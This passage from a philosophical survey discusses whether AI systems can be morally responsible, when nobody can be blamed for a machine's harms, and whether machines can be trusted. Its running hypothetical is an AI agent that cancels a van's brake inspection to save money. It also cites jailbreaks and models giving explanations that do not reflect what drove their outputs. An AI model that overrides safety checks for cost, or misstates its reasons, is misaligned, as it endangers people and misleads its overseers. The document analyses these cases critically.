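They mean this to hold for all robots, however sophisticated, because of what a robot is.

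Altehenger and her colleagues briefly mention the reply that learning robots can acquire goals their makers never gave them, much as people are born with some desires and later acquire others. This reply partly fits the van case. The firm gave the agent the aim of cutting costs, word for word, but nobody there decided that a brake inspection was a cost like any other. That judgment came out of the agent's training in ways its makers may not have foreseen, so it isn't simply the firm's intention passed on through the agent.

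Their main reply, which doesn't rely on learning, is that how a man became ruthless has no bearing on whether he is ruthless. A terrible childhood, or wicked neuroscientists tampering with his brain, might make it unfair to sanction him, but they argue that it would still be fitting to disapprove of what he does. Wolf's JoJo is an example. If this is right, engineered goals threaten a machine's accountability but not its attributability.

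Sekatskaya takes the manipulation worry more seriously. She argues that a digital agent can be free only if it can change its own character over time, in line with its own values and without its programmers overriding them. A model that its developers can retrain whenever they dislike its behaviour doesn't seem to meet that condition. She expects future systems to meet it, but doesn't say that present ones do.

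### What goes on inside a language model

The objections so far would apply to a robot of any design. Two papers from 2026 argue from the way language models in particular work. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues as follows, leaving out a step about free will:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to things.
2. Such an agent needs states that mean something to it, and it must be able to take its acts as its own.
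3. Models of the kind behind today's chatbots have neither.
4. So these models are not morally responsible.

Keshet illustrates the need for meaning with a thermometer. If it reads 22°C in a freezing room, it has malfunctioned, but it hasn't made a mistake, because the reading means something only to the people who look at it. He thinks the same is true of a language model. It calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and a sampling procedure picks one. The same prompt can therefore produce different outputs, but he calls this randomness, not choice. A model may produce a statement that people ought to keep their promises in one conversation and a justification for breaking them in the next, and on his account it can't reconcile the two or treat either as binding. He adds that models that write out reasoning steps first work the same way.

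Sampling matters less to Keshet's argument than the title suggests. One of the sampling methods he lists always picks the most probable token, and a model using it involves no chance. He would presumably deny that this model is responsible too, so the argument depends on whether anything inside the model means something to the model.

List and Sekatskaya both give reasons to think that a language model may do more than predict text. Sekatskaya argues that the objection that a model merely predicts text confuses the task it is trained on with the mechanism it develops to perform that task. If the most efficient way to predict what people write is to build an internal model of the world they write about, then training may produce one. List cites evidence that it sometimes does, including Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark's finding that language models had formed representations of where places are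 and when events happened, and that these held up when the wording of the prompt changed. List also points out that a low-level description doesn't refute a higher-level one, just as describing the neurons that fire when a person votes doesn't show that she votes without reasons.

This reply relies on functionalism, the view that a state is a belief or a desire because of the causal role it plays. Keshet objects that matching a person's inputs and outputs doesn't make a system's states meaningful to it. But functionalism is about causal roles inside the system, which Gurnee and Tegmark were looking for. Keshet's argument about ownership is stronger, because an agent that keeps no record of having cancelled the inspection can't later stand by the decision or take it back.

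Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues from training instead of sampling. Her target is systems whose makers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer:

1. To be governed by norms, a system must be able to treat some limits as absolute, and to stop when it reaches one whatever it would gain by going on.
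2. Systems that optimise put every value on a single scale and always continue towards the highest score.
3. So such systems cannot be governed by norms, and they bear no responsibility.

If accuracy adds 100 points to a system's score, Sarma argues, the system will give up accuracy as soon as doing so adds 101 points for user satisfaction. She argues that training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't help, because it only adds another consideration that can be outweighed. She takes the success of "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse, as a sign of this.

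Sarma considers the objection that people optimise too, for things like money and status. She answers that optimising doesn't account for everything people do. Evolution selected for reproductive success, but the creatures it produced don't constantly calculate theirs. They act on the mechanisms evolution gave them, which can include a capacity to stop.

But this answer seems to fit language models as well. The reward shapes a model during training, but the finished model doesn't normally consult or calculate the reward when it runs. It too runs on whatever mechanisms training left behind. Those might include something that works like an absolute limit, but one would have to look inside to find out. Requiring absolute limits is also a problem, because a strict utilitarian believes that any moral consideration can be outweighed, and nobody excuses her from responsibility for that reason. Sarma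 could answer that the utilitarian still has the capacity to treat a limit as absolute and merely chooses not to use it.

### Responding to reasons

Sekatskaya thinks that current models already respond to reasons to some extent. She borrows a test from Fischer and Ravizza, whose account of control appeared earlier:

1. A system is weakly responsive to reasons if there is at least one other situation in which it would recognise a good enough reason to act differently, and would act on it.
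2. Current models often adjust what they do to the reasons in front of them.
3. So current models are, to some degree, responsive to reasons.

Her example is a friend's mediocre novel. When someone asks for an opinion of the manuscript, a model meant to be helpful, honest and harmless can't simply follow a rule. It has to work out how much truth this person needs and how to put it.

Champagne, writing in 2021 about robots in general, answers arguments of this type with the example of a piece of iron, which reliably rusts in a wet environment without thinking of its surroundings as wet. But iron responds to water in the same way whatever the reasons for or against rusting. If the supervisor had told the AI agent that van 14 had been pulling to the left when it braked, the agent might well have kept the inspection, and it might have done so however she phrased it. That is at least the pattern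 one would expect from something that takes in a reason.

A bigger problem is that the test is easy to pass. Fischer and Ravizza themselves thought weak responsiveness was not enough for moral responsibility. They required a regular, intelligible pattern of recognising reasons, and an agent that had come to see itself as a fair target of other people's reactions. A model that keeps the inspection when told about van 14, but drops it when someone rewrites the same report as a table, would pass the weak test and fail theirs. Sekatskaya claims only that current models show some responsiveness, and her argument is enough to support that.

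### The ruthless taxi

Altehenger and her colleagues make the most detailed case for machine blameworthiness, and it concerns only attributability. They imagine Travis, a taxi driver who cares only about profit. One dark night he finds a man lying in a lane too narrow to drive around him. Turning back would take time, his passengers are deep in conversation, and nobody else is watching, so Travis runs the man over. Tesber is a self-driving taxi with the same single goal, and it has learned that breaking traffic rules is profitable when nobody sees. In the same situation, it reasons the same way and runs the man over.

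Travis is plainly ruthless. To show that Tesber is blameworthy as well, they use an account of quality of will by Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder:

1. If an act happens because the agent has no desire, for its own sake, for something right or good, then the agent is blameworthy for the act.
2. A system like Tesber can have desires of this basic kind.
3. Tesber has no desire to avoid killing people.
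4. That lack explains why it ran the man over.
5. So Tesber is blameworthy for running him over.

Whether a machine can have desires depends on what a desire is, and they consider four theories. On the first, a desire is a tendency to do whatever one believes will bring something about. On the second, it is a state whose function is to cause such behaviour, and a designer can give it that function. On the third, to desire an outcome is to have a learning system that treats it as a reward, which is how many AI systems learn. Tesber could have desires on any of these three theories. On the fourth, a desire is a disposition to feel pleasure or displeasure, so the answer depends on whether machines can feel.

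Most absences explain nothing, but according to Arpaly and Schroeder, an absence can explain an event if the missing thing could easily have been present. A lack of rain explains why crops fail, because rain could easily have come. The crops would also have survived if aliens had brought eternal life to Earth, but that absence doesn't explain why they failed. Tesber's lack of a desire not to kill people likewise explains the killing, because its programmers could easily have given it that desire.

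This also gives Altehenger and her colleagues an answer to the objection that toddlers and rattlesnakes would be blameworthy too. A rattlesnake could not easily have had a desire to spare human life, so its lack of one doesn't explain the bite. But this answer makes a taxi's character depend on its spare memory, which is strange. Suppose two taxis run identical software, but one has an old chip with no room for any further goals. Only the other taxi would be ruthless, although both would do the same thing for the same reasons. Altehenger and her colleagues' fallback is to accept that some animals and small children are blameworthy in this thin sense. That may be the better answer, since blame in this sense justifies disapproval but not punishment. They assume that Smith is wrong to think there is only one kind of moral responsibility, because the fallback would be much harder to accept if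 she were right.

The van agent is a less clear case than Tesber. Its makers probably trained it to avoid harming people, so it may have something like the desire that Tesber lacks. If that desire was too weak to outweigh the saving, then on this account the cancellation reflects badly on the agent. Or perhaps the agent never connected "brake inspection" on the calendar with anyone getting hurt, which would be closer to ignorance than to indifference. Its behaviour alone doesn't show which happened, but researchers who examine what a model represents internally might one day be able to tell.

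### Giving answers

In *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*, Tigard (2021) defines technological answerability as the capacity to recognise people's demands for reasons and respond to them accordingly. He argues that being answerable means being open to such demands, and that some machines can be answerable because they have this capacity. If asked why it cancelled the inspection, the van agent will reply with three fluent paragraphs.

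Champagne objects that holding something responsible doesn't make it responsible. He imagines a tourist in China whom officials accuse of spying. State television broadcasts the story and a billion people blame him, but he still doesn't know where the secret briefcase is. The example shows that a crowd can be wrong about what somebody did or knew, which Tigard needn't deny. Tigard's conclusion is also modest, since he concedes in *Artificial Moral Responsibility* that ways of holding machines responsible will differ from the robust responsibility people ascribe to each other.

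Champagne's stronger objection is that a robot can act on one set of principles and report another, because the components that produce the most convincing explanations need not be the ones that produce the best performance. Sarma cites a similar finding about language models, which wrote out plausible reasoning for conclusions that in fact depended on how the question was framed. *Should Care Robots Answer?* makes sincerity one of the requirements for answerability and concludes that care robots still cannot fully meet those requirements. If the van agent composed an explanation afterwards, without access to whatever led to the cancellation, the explanation would be neither sincere nor insincere.

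People also make up reasons after the fact, often without noticing. But a person who gives a reason is usually held to it. If the supervisor says that she skipped the list because she was short of time, her employer can give her more time and expect her to read the next one. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) bases its account of moral standing on this kind of scorekeeping, in which speakers keep track of what they and others have committed themselves to. To have standing is to have a place in that practice. On this account, people assess what a language model produces, but the model doesn't keep score itself, so it has no standing. Whether it has the right inner capacities is secondary. If the van agent promises to leave safety checks alone and then starts the next morning with no record of having said so, it is hard to see who made the promise. The firm could weaken this objection by giving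 the agent a memory that carried the promise forward and shaped what it did, though *Asymmetric Communication* would presumably still call this bookkeeping on the firm's part.

### Do the two sides disagree about machines?

Sparrow need not disagree with Altehenger and her colleagues about any fact concerning machines. He is asking about punishment, while they are asking what an act shows about the thing that did it. Proof that no computer can feel anything would strengthen his conclusion, but they would lose only one of their four theories of desire and could still call Tesber ruthless. Hakli and Mäkelä need not disagree with them either, if they mean the kind of responsibility that makes harsh treatment deserved. Floridi and Sanders hardly disagree with the critics, since they never claimed that their mindless agents were responsible.

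Other disagreements are about what the machines are like, and clarification would not settle them. Keshet thinks that nothing inside a language model means anything to it. If so, Tesber's software counterpart in the maintenance office has no values for its acts to express, and it is not responsible even in the sense of attributability. List and Sekatskaya think such a model may well have beliefs and goals. Sarma thinks that training makes real limits impossible, while Sekatskaya thinks that current models already weigh what they ought to say. Evidence about the machines' internal workings could change these views, though Keshet might say that no such evidence bears on what a state means to the system that has it.

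For a present-day AI agent such as the one that cancelled the inspection, the arguments come out differently for each sense of responsibility:

| Sense | What the agent has | What it lacks, or what nobody knows |
|---|---|---|
| Attributability | Goals and trade-offs that help to explain what it did | Whether those goals mean anything to it, and whether it registered the danger |
| Answerability | The ability to recognise a demand for reasons and reply | Assurance that the reply reports what led to the act, and any lasting commitment to it |
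| Moral accountability | Makers who can correct, restrict or retrain it | Anything it is known to suffer or lose, and any real say over its own goals |

Attributability is the most plausible of the three kinds of responsibility, in the thin sense that Altehenger and her colleagues defend. It would then be literally true that the agent cared too little about safety. Even this assumes that a goal can be the agent's own without the agent feeling anything about it. Answerability fits only partly, and moral accountability is the least plausible. Accountability would require a machine that could suffer, or at least one with something of its own to lose, and it would have to be fair to sanction that machine for goals that others had trained into it.

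Sparrow's claim that machines can't suffer and Véliz's claim that they feel nothing are the premises that depend on whether machines are conscious. The theory that desires are dispositions to feel raises the same uncertainty. Anyone convinced that an AI agent could suffer would have to drop Sparrow's objection to punishing it, but would also have a new reason not to punish it, because punishment could hurt it.

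Johnson, like Hakli and Mäkelä, puts the most weight on where a system's goals come from. That question is partly factual. Developers know what they rewarded, but they often don't know which goals resulted, and a goal that nobody chose is harder to attribute to somebody else. The rest of the question is about fairness, and philosophers haven't settled it for human beings like JoJo either.

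## Whether anyone is responsible when the machine is not

If the van agent is not accountable for the crash, a person behind it may be, although Matthias argued in 2004 that when a machine learns, there may be no such person.

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias starts from how people ordinarily divide responsibility for machines. The manual tells an operator what her machine will do, which gives her control over it, so she is responsible for what happens when she runs it as described. If the machine does something else, its manufacturer is responsible. Even with a candle, a man who burns down his house is to blame if the candle was ordinary, but the manufacturer is to blame if it exploded.

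Machines that learn upset this arrangement because they go on changing after they leave the factory. In outline, Matthias argues:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it and knew the relevant facts.
2. A machine that learns as it works comes to behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control.
3. So neither of them is responsible for that behaviour.
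4. The machine isn't responsible either.
5. So nobody is.

Matthias hardly argues for the fourth step, because he is interested in the human side, and he spends most of his effort on the second. In one example, a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually approach the best possible, but not what the lift will do on a given morning. In another example, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery and runs into a small child. Matthias argues that such errors are not ordinary defects, since a machine that learns by trial and error has to be allowed some errors.

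He also describes programmers gradually losing control over their programs. Anyone can inspect an ordinary program line by line, but what a neural network has learned is spread across many numerical weights, and Matthias thought people could only test it from outside. This is less true than it was, because researchers can now read some of what a network represents. If the network keeps learning in use, even a recent test may be out of date. A human supervisor cannot always step in either. For example, a program that diagnoses lung cancer in remote areas is used because no pathologist is available there.

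Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or face harms that its usual ideas of responsibility don't cover.

### A harder van case

The van crash, as told so far, is a poor example of a responsibility gap. The supervisor could have read the list and kept the inspection, and the firm wrote an instruction about costs that left out safety. Matthias's argument doesn't excuse either of them.

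Suppose instead that the calendar software has an obscure fault that drops a van's inspection if it falls on a day the van changes depot. Over several months the agent learns that vans that change depot often cost less to maintain, so it moves vans more. The firm has forbidden it to cancel safety checks, and it never cancels one. The supervisor reads every transfer, and each looks harmless. The firm and the agent's maker have tested the system as thoroughly as anyone could reasonably ask. Then a van misses its brake inspection and hits the cyclist.

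Everybody now has a plausible excuse. If a human planner had noticed that transfers made inspections disappear, and had used this to save money, the cyclist would have had somebody to resent. That comparison is probably the best reason to think that this case leaves a gap in responsibility, which a lightning strike does not.

A gap also differs from not knowing whom to blame, because in a true gap an investigator who knew everything would still find nobody responsible. Lauwaert and Oimann illustrate the difference with the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crewman had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the designers had also made mistakes. Several people were responsible, though it was hard to say how responsible each was.

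### Punishment, explanation and duty

Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together. Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), separates compensation from punishment. He thinks that insurance or changes to liability rules could get victims their money, but that the wish to see someone punished is harder to satisfy. His argument, slightly shortened, is:

1. When an agent causes harm, people look for someone who deserves to be punished for it.
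2. As robots do more, they will cause more harm.
3. Robots don't deserve punishment, and often their makers won't either, having neither intended the harm nor been reckless or grossly negligent.
4. So people will often look for a deserving target when there is none.

For the first step, he cites evidence that people readily see agency where there is none, punish rule-breakers even when they end up worse off themselves, and punish more blameworthy offenders more severely. In support of the third step, he adds that even when some blame falls on the makers, it may be spread thinly over a large team in which nobody had much control.

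A believer in retribution can object that if nobody deserves punishment, nobody is escaping it, so there is no gap. Danaher accepts this, but the gap he describes is between the punishment people want and the punishment anyone deserves, and he worries about how people will respond. They may pick a scapegoat or lose faith in courts that can't give them a culprit. In the depot version of the van case, the public might campaign to have the supervisor sacked.

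One proposed remedy is to treat the heads of robotics companies like military commanders, who answer for their troops. Danaher cites Tomoyuki Yamashita, the Japanese general whom the Americans executed for his soldiers' crimes in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly didn't know about the crimes. Announcing such a rule in advance would give executives fair warning and a reason to be careful, but it wouldn't make a careful executive culpable.

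*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) sorts the problem by the kind of responsibility at risk. Its "culpability" is close to moral accountability as defined earlier, and its "moral accountability" is closer to answerability.

| Their term | What may be missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability gap | A person who merits blame | An avoidable crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
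| Moral accountability gap | A person who can explain the decision | A doctor who can't tell a patient the reasons for a computer-aided diagnosis |
| Public accountability gap | An official who can explain and justify a decision to citizens | A welfare system whose private contractor can't or won't say what went wrong |
| Active responsibility gap | People who see their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to do it | A manager who sincerely thinks that her product's effects on privacy are not her concern |

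Learning machines are only one cause of these gaps. Large bureaucracies could leave nobody to blame even before they used AI. In public agencies, power has also moved from case workers to programmers and data analysts, whom citizens can't meet.

The active responsibility gap is unlike the others on the list because it may make more people culpable. The manager has a duty but fails to see it, and if she should have seen it, she is to blame for what follows.

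### Responsibility for the gamble

The most common reply to Matthias is that people can be responsible for releasing something whose behavior they can't predict. Lauwaert and Oimann compare a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon with an officer who arms a child soldier. If the child kills civilians, most people would blame the officer, even though he could not control what the child did. Likewise, the owner of a self-driving car knows, or ought to know, that it might hit a cyclist, although he can't know when.

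Matthias comes close to this reply in two footnotes. He grants that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without advertising the dangers, but calls that a different point. He also writes that knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run very near their best doesn't guarantee against errors, and so doesn't help with responsibility. That seems wrong, because someone who knows the odds but not the outcome is gambling, and people are often responsible for their gambles.

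The argument has been fiercest over weapons. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asks whether the programmer, the commanding officer or the machine would be responsible if an autonomous weapon did what would normally count as a war crime. He argues that a gap in responsibility arises when the weapon makes its own choices. As Himmelreich (2019) notes, Sparrow accepts that if the weapon were merely unpredictable, using it would be like firing long-range artillery, and the officer who gave the order would remain responsible.

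Himmelreich denies that this takes away the commander's control. Roughly, he thinks she has enough control if the harm depends on her order, so that in similar situations it would happen if she deployed the weapon and not if she didn't, even if she doesn't pick the target. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* describes a related view from Sven Nyholm, that people who supervise and direct a machine can be responsible for what it does without controlling the immediate causes, much as they can for human subordinates. But Himmelreich deliberately leaves out the knowledge condition, so even if he is right about control, an unforeseeable harm could still leave a responsibility gap. Lauwaert and Oimann concede this too.

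Blame then depends largely on how specific the foresight has to be. In the depot version, the firm knew that its agent might do something unsafe, but did not know that inspections could vanish on moving days. If that general knowledge is enough for blame, the gap almost closes, because anyone who runs a learning system knows that it may surprise them. But by that standard, anyone who hires a driver is to blame for all his crashes, since drivers are known to crash. General foresight seems to justify blame only if taking the risk was unreasonable.

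Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whose view Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, think society already knows how to live with reasonable risks. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took proper care, and people accept that nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller would accept the same from machines, provided the risk of failure is as low as technology allows and no individual bears too much of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that nobody has yet settled what proper care means for AI, and that if engineers set the standard, they will be judging themselves. They point out that courts have become less willing to let doctors alone decide what counts as medical negligence. Their reply is a good reason to be suspicious when a company calls an accident blameless, but it doesn't show that blameless accidents never happen or that they leave a gap in responsibility.

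Another weakness of the reply from gambling is that it makes people responsible for running a risk, which may be a far smaller wrong than causing the harm. A soldier who massacres prisoners is a murderer, but a commander who sends out a machine with a tiny chance of doing the same is at worst reckless, and perhaps only unlucky.

### Denying the gap

Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. As *Tragic Choices* summarises the argument, if investigators can trace the harm to a person, that person is responsible. If they can't, and the machine is not a fitting target of blame, then nobody is responsible, and it was a mistake to demand a culprit.

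The second half of this argument seems too quick. We can lack a responsible person just as a village can lack a doctor. Defenders of the gap must explain why someone ought to be responsible, and they can point out that the firm replaced a responsible human planner with a machine, which left the cyclist worse off. Tigard could answer that the cyclist has lost only a possible target for resentment, and that nobody is entitled to one.

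Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp also deny that there are responsibility gaps. They hold that no one is to blame for some of the harms, and that where blame is due, it goes indirectly to designers, manufacturers or regulators. They think people should worry about "control gaps", in which a machine has too little control over what it does to keep the risk acceptable. For the van firm, the useful question would be why nothing in the system confirmed that each inspection had taken place. Answering it might prevent another such accident, whether or not anyone is to blame for this one.

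### Too many responsible people

Kiener claims in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that AI leaves too many people responsible rather than too few, in the sense of being answerable. On his account, people are answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if they were not at fault.

Kiener's model is Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver isn't to blame, but it would be callous of him to say that the death had nothing to do with him. The parents can ask him what happened, and he owes them an answer, even if it is only that he did his best and could not stop. Kiener draws on John Gardner's idea that a reason still applies after someone fails to act on it. For example, parents who had reason to take their children to the beach today, and didn't, should take them tomorrow, or at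 least apologise. In the same way, the driver had reason to avoid hurting anyone, and having failed, he should do the next best thing, which includes answering the child's parents. Shoemaker thinks the driver isn't answerable, because the accident reflects nothing about his judgment.

Kiener then imagines Carol, who wrote a self-driving car's software, and Dan, who owns the car. The software speeds the car up when it mistakes a break in the fog for a clear road. Dan has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip badly in the wet. Neither the software's error nor the tyres would have caused a crash alone, but together they do, and Carol and Dan must each answer for all of it. A smaller contribution may make the duty to answer less pressing, but doesn't remove it. Many people are answerable once we count testers, regulators, interface designers and safety consultants.

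His requirement of causation has a strange result. Suppose Dan's settings made the car speed up, but a fault in Carol's backup system would have done so if they hadn't. On his view, Carol owes the victims no answer, because the fault in her system didn't cause the car to speed up. That may be correct about this crash, but any sensible investigator would still want to question Carol about the fault.

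In the depot version, the supervisor, the firm, the agent's maker and whoever wrote the calendar software would all be answerable to the cyclist. Kiener thinks having so many answerable parties creates a dilemma, because holding everyone answerable is impractical, while singling out a few is arbitrary and unjust. Both problems look solvable. An inquiry can question twenty people, and Kiener accepts that it may be right to approach those with more responsibility first.

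This may not answer Matthias, since nobody in the depot version is to blame, however many people owe an explanation. Kiener asks what further blame would be for if people answer properly for harm and are blamed whenever their answers reveal a fault. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would say that people who expect to escape blame have less reason to be careful, but Kiener's scheme does blame the careless if somebody finds them out. It offers less to a victim who hears six honest explanations and is still angry, though perhaps no scheme could do much about that anger without blaming an innocent person.

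### Filling the gap on purpose

If nobody is already responsible, perhaps someone can choose to take responsibility. In *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, Kiener (2022) argues that people can make themselves answerable for harm caused by AI just by declaring that they are, as a patient can permit an operation just by consenting. He rejects Champagne and Tonkens's stronger proposal that a commander can and must accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever her autonomous weapons do. On Kiener's version, the volunteer accepts only a duty to answer for the harm, and can take on that duty before or after the harm occurs.

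Kiener considers the strongest objection to be that nobody can create responsibility out of nothing by announcing it. His later theory lets him reply that the fleet manager who steps forward was already answerable, along with many others, and that her declaration permits the cyclist to single her out without being unfair to her. This reply works reasonably well for answerability, but it wouldn't work for blame, since an innocent manager doesn't become guilty by declaring that she is. Firms would also need to make sure that people volunteered freely, because a junior employee who "takes responsibility" on her boss's orders is a scapegoat.

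Gong (2025), in *Closing the Responsibility Gap*, would assign responsibility even if no one volunteers to take it. It should go mainly to people who freely exercised earlier control that led to the uncontrolled situation and who expected to benefit personally. If a director replaced the human planner with the agent in the hope of a bonus, the director would be responsible under Gong's rule. The supervisor probably would not be, having had no say and nothing to gain.

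It seems fair to make those who hoped to profit from a gamble bear its losses. Gong's claim that every supposed gap contains at least one person who meets both conditions is harder to accept. A charity might install Matthias's cancer program in a remote clinic without expecting anyone but the patients to gain. In the depot version, the rule gives a reason to make the director bear the burden but doesn't show that he did anything wrong.

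### Gaps worth having

Danaher has since argued, in *Tragic Choices*, that some responsibility gaps are welcome. He describes a doctor who can save either an 80-year-old patient or a 50-year-old, but not both. Whichever she chooses, she fails someone she had a duty to save. People cope with such choices by telling themselves there was no real conflict, by passing the decision to somebody else, or by making it and living with it. Handing the choice to a machine could spare everyone that burden, but only if people don't then look for someone to blame.

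Danaher doesn't claim that this holds for every decision, and he admits that some systems make tragic choices worse. Someone may still have to decide how the machine will choose between patients. The van crash is also unlike his example, because nobody agonised over whether to save money or save the cyclist.

Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, accepts that AI creates gaps but denies that they threaten anything people ought to care about. She argues that blaming and punishing people is already a flawed and often harmful practice, and that it does good mainly by getting people to behave responsibly and by reducing harm, neither of which requires anyone to deserve blame. She also cites Peter Königs, who replies to Danaher's worry about retribution that penalties justified purely by their future effects could still satisfy the public's desire for justice.

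If so, the firm should fix the calendar and the authorities should make other firms check theirs. But on several accounts that Gogoshin surveys, blame has a purpose that requires someone to blame. Miranda Fricker, for example, thinks its point is to get a wrongdoer to feel remorse. Gogoshin could answer that no one needs to feel remorse if there is no wrongdoer. That seems right about prevention, but the cyclist may also want someone to acknowledge what happened to him. On Kiener's account, he can have that even if there is no wrongdoer.

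### The gaps that remain

Someone is responsible for most harms that look like responsibility gaps. In the original van case, the supervisor and the firm each contributed to the crash in ways they could have avoided. A commander who sends a weapon she knows is unreliable into a crowded town is responsible for doing so, however the weapon picks its targets. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, thinks the most pressing danger is that commanders will use such systems as an excuse to give up responsibility for their own judgment. Talk of responsibility gaps could make it easier for them to do so.

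The depot version is a better candidate for a real gap in moral accountability. Nobody could reasonably have foreseen that kind of harm, running the agent was a reasonable risk, and a person who knowingly did what the agent did would have been culpable. Cases that meet all three conditions are probably rare, and each makes similar ones less likely to qualify. After the first such crash, firms know that an agent can learn to exploit a fault in the calendar, so the next firm that fails to check has no excuse. Tigard would call even the first crash an accident. Whether he is right depends on whether a firm that replaces a responsible planner with a machine still owes the cyclist a responsible person, or only a safe system.

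A partial gap may remain when someone is to blame, but for much less than what happened. If a machine massacres civilians after a commander was slightly careless in deploying it, her carelessness is out of proportion to the massacre. On Khoury's view, results don't affect blameworthiness, so there is no gap, because the commander can be blamed for all of her carelessness. But if blame should also reflect results, some of the blame for the massacre can't be assigned to anyone.

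The most common gap may be in explanation. A patient asks why the program found cancer, and neither the doctor nor the manufacturer can say. The doctor can reply "I did my best", but that doesn't explain the diagnosis. The same thing can happen to someone who has lost a welfare payment. This gap can arise without any unlikely coincidence, and even when the machine is right. It is also easier to prevent than the other gaps, because a hospital or an agency can decline to use a system whose decisions it can't explain. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would at least require that, before anyone switches such a system on, someone involved understands what it can and can't do and knows that she may have to answer for it.

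## Whether it makes sense to trust or blame a machine that is not responsible

Even if the van agent is not morally responsible for cancelling the brake inspection, the firm's drivers still have to decide whether to get into the vans it schedules, and the cyclist may be furious with it. Philosophers disagree about whether the drivers can trust the agent or only rely on it, and about whether there is any point in blaming it.

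### Reliance and betrayal

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance by defining trust as reliance on somebody's good will. Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have felt disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because they were relying on his habits and not on his good will. Reliance can also continue after trust has gone. For example, after someone has poisoned food in a shop, customers may stop trusting one another and rely instead on everybody's fear of the new security guards.

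Baier adds that people who trust someone with a thing they value usually leave some decisions to that person. A babysitter can decide how to keep a child amused, but if she repaints the nursery purple she has overstepped, however kindly she meant it. The van agent similarly overstepped when it treated a safety check as a cost. An AI agent may miss the cues that Baier thinks normal people can pick up about where their discretion ends.

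Richard Holton objected in 1994 that relying on someone's good will isn't enough for trust, since a confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will without trusting her. *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* summarises his own account of trust as reliance from a participant stance. On this view, to trust someone is to rely on them while treating them as a participant in moral life, and so to be ready to feel betrayed if they let you down and perhaps grateful if they don't.

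This makes responsibility part of trust, because someone who feels betrayed thinks the other party owed them better. If the van agent is not an appropriate target of resentment, it can't betray anyone either, and a driver who trusts it in Holton's sense is making a mistake even if the agent never misses another inspection.

*Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* also points out that reliance responds to practical reasons in a way that trust doesn't, which is a puzzle for both accounts. For example, a bonus might give a driver a good reason to rely on the agent's schedule, but no reason to trust the agent.

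### The case for reliance only

An expert group advising the European Commission proposed in 2019 that people should be able to trust AI technology itself, as well as the people and organisations behind it. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) accepts trust in the people and organisations but not in the technology.

He sorts theories of trust by the motive they require. On rational theories, trust is just a prediction that someone will do what they are trusted to do, whatever their motive. On affective theories, the trusted party must act out of good will and because someone is counting on them. On normative theories, they must be committed to doing what they ought to do, and it must be appropriate to blame them if they don't.

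Ryan grants that people can be confident in an AI system, think it competent and be vulnerable to what it does, which is all a rational theory of trust requires. But he thinks AI doesn't meet the requirements of an affective theory, because nothing matters to it, or of a normative theory, because it can't be responsible.

He then argues that rational theories describe reliance rather than trust. In an example he takes from Nancy Potter, a sexist employer treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. His staff can predict that he will treat them well, so a rational theory implies that they can trust him. That seems wrong. If he mistreated them, they would have every reason to complain, but he would not have betrayed their trust, because they never trusted him.

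Herman Tavani imagines a harder case, in which he is trying to get his wife to hospital and his robot chauffeur refuses to drive through a red light. He feels let down, but admits that it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, because its software left it no freedom to do otherwise. List would dispute that reason, since he thinks software can have alternatives at the level where we can describe it as an agent. But to betray Tavani, the robot would also have to owe him something.

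Ryan limits his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks, and describes any emotion such a system displays as a programmed response. This account fits the fraud detectors of 2020 better than a language model, whose responses nobody wrote in advance. His normative argument still holds for newer systems if they aren't responsible either.

Ryan also worries that talk of trusting machines can obscure who is responsible. If passengers think of themselves as trusting a self-driving car, its manufacturer may find it easier to dismiss a crash as the car's decision. He would prefer people to say they trust eBay, or its employees, and rely on its algorithms. On this view, the van driver should trust the firm, and can be angry with the firm if it gives an unreliable agent control of the calendar.

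### Trust without a moral expectation

Most people don't talk the way Ryan recommends. They say they trust Google Maps, or that they don't trust their phone's battery to last through a run. Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, discusses several theories under which such remarks can be literally true.

In C. Thi Nguyen's theory, to trust something is to rely on it with an unquestioning attitude. People who do this accept at once that the thing will do its job, and they tend to dismiss doubts about it. They can trust a rope or the ground in this way. The attitude is useful because people would get little done if they had to keep checking everything they depend on. But it went wrong in the maintenance office, where the supervisor approved the agent's list without reading it. She trusted the agent in Nguyen's sense, whether or not she thought it had any good will.

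Nguyen's theory has odd results for trust between people. Kant's neighbours would count as trusting him as soon as they stopped checking whether he was on time. It also appears to rule out cases Emma Gordon has described, in which people seem to trust somebody while still monitoring them.

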